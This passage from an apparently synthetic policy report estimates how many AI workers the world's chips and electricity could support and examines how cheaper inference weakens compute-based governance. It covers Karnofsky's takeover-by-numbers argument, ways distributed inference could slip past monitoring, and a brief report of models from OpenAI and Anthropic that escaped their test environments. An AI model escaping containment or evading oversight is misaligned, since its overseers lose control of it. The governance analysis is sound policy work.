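Epoch AI kept both results because the value of a GPT-5 token depends on the task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a person's thoughts. Combining the results gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI developers together have around 10,000.

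Dividing by the brain's FLOP/s gives a much lower number, about 100,000. This is 70 times smaller than Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million, although Epoch AI describes it as around 500 times smaller. The 70-fold gap overstates the disagreement because the two methods assume different working hours. A budget of 10²⁵ FLOP a day would run 116,000 brains around the clock, which equals the working time of 350,000 people on eight-hour days. Adjusting for hours reduces the gap to 20-fold, well within the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does.

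OpenAI has since disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If 44% of that still went to inference, the token method would give about 11 million workers.

### Copies of a model that nobody has built

Two other estimates concern a future model that can do whatever a person can do at a computer. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to show that AI no smarter than people could still overpower them through numbers. His 2022 essay, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes that training such a model takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running it takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so

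> 10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computation used to train the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took 100 days, the same chips could run 1.2 billion copies at once.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor also start from the training run. For 2030 they use Epoch AI's projection that the largest possible run would be 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which takes 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s over 100 days. They try several assumptions about how much computation the model needs to run. The table gives results calculated from their inputs, with one worker producing tokens at human reading speed, 238 words a minute.

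| Assumption about the model of 2030 | AI workers, running day and night |
|---|---|
| Cost per token grows in proportion to training computation | 20,000 |
| One worker needs the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 23 million |
| The model has 100 times GPT-4's parameters, and each chip runs it at a hundredth of the speed | 49 million |
| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 16 billion |

The first assumption is the least plausible, and Stewart Hunter and Taylor also favor it least. A developer can increase training computation by using more text, without increasing the computation needed to produce each token. The last assumption is optimistic for a model trained with 10,000 times GPT-4's computation. Across several years and methods, Stewart Hunter and Taylor conclude that the first AGIs would probably number between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions.

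They also allow for a model whose tokens accomplish less than a person's. If it needs 1,000 times as many tokens for the same work, the number of workers falls by a factor of 1,000. (The formula they print for this correction is upside down and would raise the number instead.)

Karnofsky's estimate is higher than Stewart Hunter and Taylor's brain-based one mainly because it assumes five times as much training computation and a tenth of the FLOP/s per worker. All these figures also depend on how many chips the developer can get. Karnofsky expected AI workers to earn money that would pay for more chips, which could quickly bring the number of workers into the billions. Stewart Hunter and Taylor thought that competition from rival developers, or government secrecy, would limit a developer to roughly the number of chips it already had. Events in 2026 support Karnofsky's view. As Anthropic's revenue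 grew rapidly, it agreed to rent one entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another from its competitor xAI. According to Epoch AI, it will pay up to $15 billion a year.

### The world's chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a model like Kimi K2.6 could produce on the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well on Epoch AI's capabilities index as GPT-5 did in August 2025, so GPT-5's tokens per workday are a reasonable stand-in for Kimi's.

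| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Output tokens per day | Workers at 240,000 tokens each | Workers at 800,000 | Workers at 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 1,730 trillion | 7.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 220 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 520 trillion | 2.2 billion | 650 million | 65 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 43 trillion | 180 million | 54 million | 5.4 million |

Every row uses the same chips and model, but the shortest prompts allow 40 times as many workers as the longest. An estimate for AI agents should use the lower rows, although the worker count in the bottom row is probably too low because agents mostly reuse stored text.

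A forecaster also has to count the same kind of token in the numerator and denominator. SemiAnalysis' analyst workday used about 15 million tokens, only about 50,000 of them output. Dividing the table's output tokens by 15 million would understate the number of workers by a factor of 300. Dividing the bottom row by 50,000 would give 860 million workers, far more than GPT-5's token counts imply.

Working in dollars avoids the problem. If each of the 3.4 million chips costs its owner $1.86 an hour, as SemiAnalysis estimates for the GB200, together they cost $152 million a day. The analyst workday cost Anthropic an estimated $4.35, so

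> $152 million ÷ $4.35 ≈ 35 million workers

This figure is lower than most of those in the table, partly because Anthropic's model is probably larger than Kimi, and partly because real operators don't tune their racks as well or use them as fully as Epoch AI assumes. The brain method gives even fewer workers. AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. At 10% utilisation, they match 1.6 million brains, or about 5 million people working eight-hour days.

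The most defensible estimate is that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run tens of millions of AI workers doing work like the analysts'. A few hundred million is possible with a cheaper model. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, so the figures for the end of 2026 would be about three times as high.

### Electricity for half the world's work

About 3.6 billion people have jobs. If each works 250 days a year, half of all their work comes to 450 billion workdays. The analyst workday took about 3.6 kilowatt-hours, which gives

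> 450 billion × 3.6 kilowatt-hours ≈ 1,600 terawatt-hours a year

The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, so this would be about 5% of its electricity.

The table shows how much the number of AI workers depends on the energy per workday. Two rows use GPT-5's token counts with the 1 to 4 joules per output token measured for models like Kimi. Another row assumes that a workday takes 12 million tokens at $1.40 per million, that running the model costs 60% of that price, and that electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour makes up 12% of that running cost.

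| Basis | Kilowatt-hours per workday | Terawatt-hours a year | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brains, for comparison | 0.16 | 72 | 0.2% |
| 800,000 output tokens at 1 joule | 0.22 | 100 | 0.3% |
| Analyst workday | 3.6 | 1,600 | 5% |
| 8 million output tokens at 4 joules | 8.9 | 4,000 | 13% |
| Higher token price and electricity share | 20 | 9,100 | 29% |

These estimates are all based on work that AI already does, which may be the easiest to automate. If the remaining work took ten times as many tokens, the analyst figure would rise to half the world's electricity. Better software and chips would lower it. If software alone cut the energy per task 3-fold a year, a tenfold increase in tokens would set the forecast back by only about two years.

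Chip supply would probably become an obstacle before electricity. Spread evenly over the year, 1,600 terawatt-hours is 185 gigawatts. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 needed about 18 gigawatts, a tenth as much, based on the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent implied by OpenAI's disclosure. The work would take 35 times as many Blackwell chips as Nvidia had sold by then. At 3.4-fold growth a year, the world would have enough chips by late 2028, but only if all of them were used for this work.

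That growth may not last. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep quadrupling their computing capacity for more than a few years unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

### What a headcount hides

Equal numbers of workers can finish work at very different speeds. At Epoch AI's minimum speed of 35 tokens per second, one copy of a model takes about 6 hours to write 800,000 tokens and 63 hours to write 8 million. A person would finish either piece of work in eight hours. An operator can run more copies at once, but that shortens a job only if its parts don't depend on one another.

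Idle time lowers the real number of workers. The estimates from Epoch AI's model are for racks running at full capacity day and night, but office workers send most of their requests during the day. Agents also have to wait for people. In the six months before OpenAI published its September report, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so a billion AI workers would need many human supervisors.

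The quality of AI work varies, even within one profession. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of that gain may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The same chips could therefore supply many useful monitors but few useful engineers, and they supply no workers for a task that no model can do.

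Token output can also convert to a large number of workers without replacing much labour. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. If one in nine is output, that is 49 trillion output tokens a day, equivalent to 6 to 60 million workers by GPT-5's token counts. But much of this text is search summaries and chat.

### A check from OpenAI's researchers

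A headcount of AI workers can be far from the work people get out of AI. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October. That would buy 166 AI workers at $14.50 a workday, the price of the analyst work. But agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and The Rundown AI notes that running time is a poor guide to the quality of the output.

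A survey of 101 people at OpenAI suggests a much lower value. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without, so the agents add about two thirds of a worker per researcher. If the agents cost $2,400 a day per researcher, one worker-day of added output costs $3,600, about 250 times the price of the analyst workday.

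This comparison is rough because the respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and researchers who pay nothing for tokens have little reason to limit their use. OpenAI's research is also harder than making charts and dashboards. Still, if inference costs OpenAI 30% of its list price, the share assumed for Anthropic, $3,600 of tokens costs $1,080 to produce. At that cost, the Blackwell chips that could do the work of 35 million analysts could do the work of only about 140,000 researchers.

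Few people could use AI at the $2,400 level. At the same 30%, each of them would need $720 worth of computing a day, and the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could support only about 210,000 such users. Epoch AI estimates that there are 30 million software engineers in the world, about 47% of whom used AI daily in 2025. If those 14 million all used as much as OpenAI's median researcher, they would need 67 times as many chips as had been sold.

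Most people use far less, but usage is rising quickly. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher's output tokens at the company rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. The median daily bill then rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

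### Competition for the chips

Worldwide token use is growing about 10-fold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. If one token in nine is output, current use takes up only about 3% of what the Blackwell chips could produce with short prompts. At these growth rates, demand would catch up with capacity in a little over three years, or in about two with 25,000-token prompts. These estimates are uncertain because some of the growth comes from small models that need less computing per token. Epoch AI expects that when large models become scarce, their prices will rise and everyday users will move to smaller ones.

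AI workers also compete with other uses of the same chips. In Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, OpenAI used 56% of its computing capacity for training and experiments. A developer with that split could more than double its number of AI workers by moving all its capacity to inference, but it would stop improving its models. Google and Meta use many of their chips to recommend videos, posts and advertisements. The five developers with the most computing capacity probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

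The leading developers can therefore add workers faster than the world adds chips, but only for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the capacity in use at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples. After five years, they hold about 80%. From then on, they could add workers only about as fast as manufacturers add chips, unless each worker needed less computing.

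## Work out what cheaper inference means for compute governance

Governments that want to regulate AI have looked to chips because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing power easier to control. Large AI systems are detectable because they often need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in one place. Chips are physical objects, so governments can keep them from some buyers. Computing power is easy to measure and report. Finally, a few firms dominate the main steps of chipmaking.

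The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Ownership of the world's AI computing capacity is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of it at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth.

Outsiders can't yet count chips precisely. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The chips needed for a million AI workers would equal 3–6% of the difference between the number sold and the number running.

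### Rules that depend on quantities of compute

| Rule | What it measures | State |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, and clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export controls on chips | Operations per second multiplied by bits per number | In force since 2022, revised several times |
| Draft treaty from MIRI | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |

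The draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025 would ban training above its limit and require monitoring of larger clusters. No treaty in force caps training compute or cluster size. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the EU renewed its push for a global pact on AI.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a model counts as a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

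The threshold dates from 2023. Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. An internal note put a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April, experts expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

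*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU law, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none of them ties any duty to inference. Cheaper inference therefore lets people do more with a trained model without changing the regulated quantity.

### More workers per chip, and capable models on small machines

Under the draft treaty, a group could own 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. With today's AI, that is enough to do the work of about 70 analysts, if so small a cluster ran as efficiently as a large data centre. Because the treaty counts computing capacity, better chips would not raise the number of analysts, but better software would. If better software cut the computing needed for a task to a third each year, the same cluster could do the work of 700 analysts after about two years and 14,000 after about five.

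Capable models already run on hardware far below any reporting threshold. For example, Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights fit in one server with eight H100s. That server can do 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than a ten-thousandth of the level at which the American order required a report.

A model like this can also stay under the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with 32 billion active parameters would reach the threshold only after training on 52 trillion tokens. In 2025, Moonshot reported training the first Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, though it trained later versions further.

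### The power needed for a million workers

The analyst's workday took about 3.6 kilowatt-hours. A million of them every day, spread over 24 hours, need

> 1,000,000 × 3.6 kilowatt-hours ÷ 24 hours = 150 megawatts

A 10-fold gain in efficiency would reduce this to 15 megawatts. A 200-fold gain, roughly the room for improvement that Ho and colleagues found in conventional chips, would reduce it to 0.75 megawatts. The table also shows results for other estimates of what a workday requires. Its last row assumes that each worker needs the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for eight hours a day, supplied by chips that run at 10% utilisation and draw 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

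| Basis | Now | After a 10-fold gain | After a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 output tokens at 1 joule | 9 MW | 0.9 MW | 0.05 MW |
| Analyst workday | 150 MW | 15 MW | 0.75 MW |
| 8 million output tokens at 4 joules | 370 MW | 37 MW | 1.9 MW |
| Brain's computation | 3,700 MW | 370 MW | 18 MW |

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so their heat output falls by the same factor as their power use. A 150-megawatt site needs its own substation and a large cooling plant, which are hard to hide. At 0.75 megawatts, the same workforce would draw about as much power as six of today's GB200 racks, which fit in an ordinary commercial building.

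How soon this happens depends on whether the gains come from hardware alone or from software too. If hardware alone improved 40% a year, a 10-fold gain would take about seven years and a 200-fold gain about 16. If software also improved 3-fold a year, and its gains saved energy as well as money, these times would fall to 1.6 and 3.7 years.

Hardware and software gains also have different effects under different limits. If chips do ten times as much computation per joule, a limit in megawatts allows ten times as much computation, but a limit in FLOP/s allows no more than before. If software needs a tenth of the operations, both limits allow ten times as many AI workers. A million analysts' worth of work takes about 97,000 GB200 chips today. In a single cluster, these chips could do 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, about twice the reporting threshold in the American order. Tenfold better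 hardware would not change the FLOP/s needed for this work, but tenfold better software would cut it to about a fifth of the threshold.

An operator could also divide the work among many buildings. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that training benefits greatly from having its chips in one data centre, while inference is much easier to spread out. A regulator who watches only the largest sites could therefore miss a large AI workforce. Patterns of power use might help inspectors a little to distinguish inference from training. Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Scientific American that training is continuous while inference peaks when users are awake. However, AI workers that run through the night would make this difference harder to detect.

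### Buying performance with inference

Ord's main concern is that developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task. As a rule of thumb, Ord adds up factors of ten:

> effective training scale = factors of ten in training + 0.7 × factors of ten in extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times as much inference performs about as well as a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, because the equivalent exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. A model trained with a tenth of the EU's threshold can therefore perform about as well as one trained with about 100 times the threshold.

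Falling inference costs make it cheaper to substitute inference for training. If inference costs 200 times less, a user can buy 200 times as much for the same price, which by Ord's rule is worth about 40 times as much training. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would then perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁶. This probably overstates the effect on most work, because extra inference helps most where a computer can check the answer, and many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of computation. But developers have been raising that limit. OpenAI showed a version of o3 that used 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

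Ord also expected some effects that would make governance easier. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the day it is ready. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give governments time to study them. Stolen or openly released weights would be worth less, because anyone using them would still have to pay for inference.

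These benefits would be temporary if costs kept falling. In the first cost scenario, software and hardware improvements together cut costs 3.9-fold a year, so inference that costs 100 times too much would become affordable in 3.4 years. But the damage to training thresholds would grow as inference got cheaper.

A developer could also keep its best models inside the company and use them to train better ones. Ord warned that outsiders might then not know how capable AI had become, because the EU's rules require oversight only once a company deploys a model. Ansari cites a later legal analysis that found the EU AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how those duties apply to inference. Ord recommends requiring developers to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans, which would help under either reading of the law.

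### Who gains most from efficiency

Efficiency helps newcomers because a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Efficiency also helps leaders because a given budget buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

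Their paper is about training, where the access effect has been large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. If the cost of training language models fell at the same rate, a developer with $1 million could match GPT-4 after 3.5 years and an individual with $10,000 after seven. A threshold set for $100 million projects would not apply to either of them.

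Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, expects a more abrupt change. He argues that a new kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, could reach human-level AI on a few consumer chips. The brain estimates are compatible with this, since Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the maximum 16-bit speed of one H100, but they aren't evidence that anyone is close to finding such an algorithm. If Byrnes is right, compute governance could fail soon after the discovery, and cost trends wouldn't help anyone predict it.

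Pilz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that regulating the largest holders of chips addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". If models become dangerous above some level of performance, the developer with the most computing power reaches that level first and has moved further ahead by the time smaller developers get there. Regulators can therefore learn what is coming by concentrating on a few companies. Leaders have also raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.

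The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better classifier now adds little and smaller developers can catch up. The same would happen with a dangerous capability if modest skill were enough to cause great harm. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a specialised biological model that took only 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

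Both effects also apply to inference. Cheaper inference lets a small group run a useful number of AI workers and the owner of a million chips run many more. The ratio between them stays the same if both use the same software, but some harms depend on absolute numbers. A small group that can run the 1,000 AI workers it needs for a cyberattack is just as dangerous when a large company can run a billion, unless the company uses some of them for defence.

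### How long a lead lasts

Newcomers don't have to wait for training to become cheap if a well-funded developer releases a model's weights. The most capable open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months between January and June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The lead is longer in one comparison, where Kimi K2.6, the best open model in May 2026, only matched GPT-5, which was then nine months old. Epoch AI also describes the average gap as comparable to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. A regulator who learns of a dangerous capability when a closed model comes out might therefore have four to nine months before an open model has it too. It takes longer, up to about a year, for the capability to reach a model that runs on a home computer.

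These figures compare public releases, so regulators would get more time if developers had to report new capabilities during internal testing. If someone stole the weights, the lead could end in a day. Four months is also an average over many abilities, so open models may take more or less time to match a particular dangerous one.

The lead in the number of AI workers lasts much longer. At the end of 2025, a group with 1,000 H100s and an equally good open model could have run only one AI worker for every 1,700 that OpenAI could run. If costs fell 3.9-fold a year, the group would need about five and a half years to match the number OpenAI could run in 2025, and OpenAI would have added many more by then. Controlling large chip holdings is therefore a weak way to keep a capability secret or exclusive, but a better way to limit how many copies a small group can run.

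### Thresholds that move

The most direct response is to update the thresholds, but legislators first have to decide what a threshold is for. If it should keep covering models as capable as those of 2023, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. At a 2.7-fold gain a year, 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 corresponds to 5 × 10²³ in 2026. If it should cover only the leading models, it has to rise with the compute used to train them. Epoch AI puts that growth at 4- to 5-fold a year, though data on closed models are sparse after early 2025. At 4-fold, the threshold would now be 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 1,000 times higher than under the first aim.

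*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, recommends raising the compute threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one covers less capable models than legislators intended. Raising it would reduce the number of regulated models, but it would also make it easier for capable models to stay below the threshold.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews for the EU. They suggest that regulators check a developer's claims by comparing two measures of training compute, one based on the hardware used and the other on the number of parameters. They also propose that developers notify the regulator when committing resources, before training starts.

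This approach depends on a forecast of how fast training becomes more efficient. A threshold meant to track a fixed capability would be off by a factor of seven after two years without a review. It would fail sooner if a new method suddenly made training more efficient, or if most of a model's ability came from inference. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would cover more of the risk but make the boundary harder to draw.

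### Rules on total inference capacity

A government could instead limit or monitor how much computing capacity each company uses to run models. Cloud providers could identify their customers and keep records, as several researchers have proposed for training. Ansari points out that inference is harder to monitor because it consists of huge numbers of small, automated requests, and inspecting them affects users' privacy.

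Such a rule needs a forecast of how many AI workers each chip can run. This number is among the hardest to forecast, and it changes quickly. With software efficiency tripling every year, a cap that allowed 100,000 workers would allow 900,000 two years later. The rule would fail if companies moved inference to unregistered machines or reported it as research, which uses the same chips.

Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen use technology that a major provider already runs. But none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and retraining the model removes some of the restrictions. The methods are useful for supervising companies that mostly cooperate, but much less useful for verifying a treaty.

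### Rules on developers and capabilities

Rules can also apply to a company or to what its model can do. In the EU, the Commission can already classify a model as a systemic risk without relying on the FLOP figure, and a panel of scientists can alert it to risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, this panel contributed questions to the inquiries about models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had got out of their test environments. Those inquiries began after incidents that a FLOP count would not have predicted.

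Another proposal is to measure a model's reach, meaning how many people use it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Commission on how to do this. Reach is less informative about AI workers than about chatbots, because a single company could run a million AI workers and count as one user.

Capability rules depend less on cost forecasts than any threshold does. They depend most on how many developers can build a dangerous model, because each one needs testing. The rules work while there are perhaps ten such developers, but a thousand would overwhelm them. They also fail when tests miss an ability or when developers' statements are wrong. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute use and test results, because the most demanding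 duties depend on what companies declare.

### Mechanisms on the chip

Engineers could build controls into the hardware. A chip might report its location, limit how many other chips it connects to, or stop working without a renewed licence. Limits on connections would hinder large training runs more than inference, because a single server can already run a capable model.

The main input is how much useful work chips without the controls can do. The world's AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year and every new chip from 2026 on had the controls, chips sold earlier would make up only 4% of capacity by the end of 2028. But if software also improved 3-fold a year, those old chips could do 27 times as much work as in 2025, so their smaller share would not make them any less dangerous. Chips eventually wear out, so this problem shrinks if governments act early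 and software progress slows.

On-chip controls would also fail if people could tamper with them, or if consumer hardware without them became good enough. A law that covers only chips above a certain FLOP/s rating might not apply to new kinds of chip, such as analogue chips or chips wired for a single model, because they may not have a meaningful rating.

### Preparing for wide access

If a capability will spread anyway, governments can use the time before it does to reduce the harm. Pilz and colleagues recommend that leading developers test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find with governments. Defenders could then use the most advanced models to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Governments could also control other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

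Success depends on whether the lead is long enough to put a defence in place. Four months may be enough to repair widely used software, but it is too short to build new vaccine factories or replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations. Governments would have to start work on these slower defences before any model has the capability, based on a forecast.

Preparation fails where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues suspect this is true of biology, since even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model designed. For such cases they propose restricting the spread of the capability early, but they doubt that even strict global oversight of chips could contain it indefinitely.
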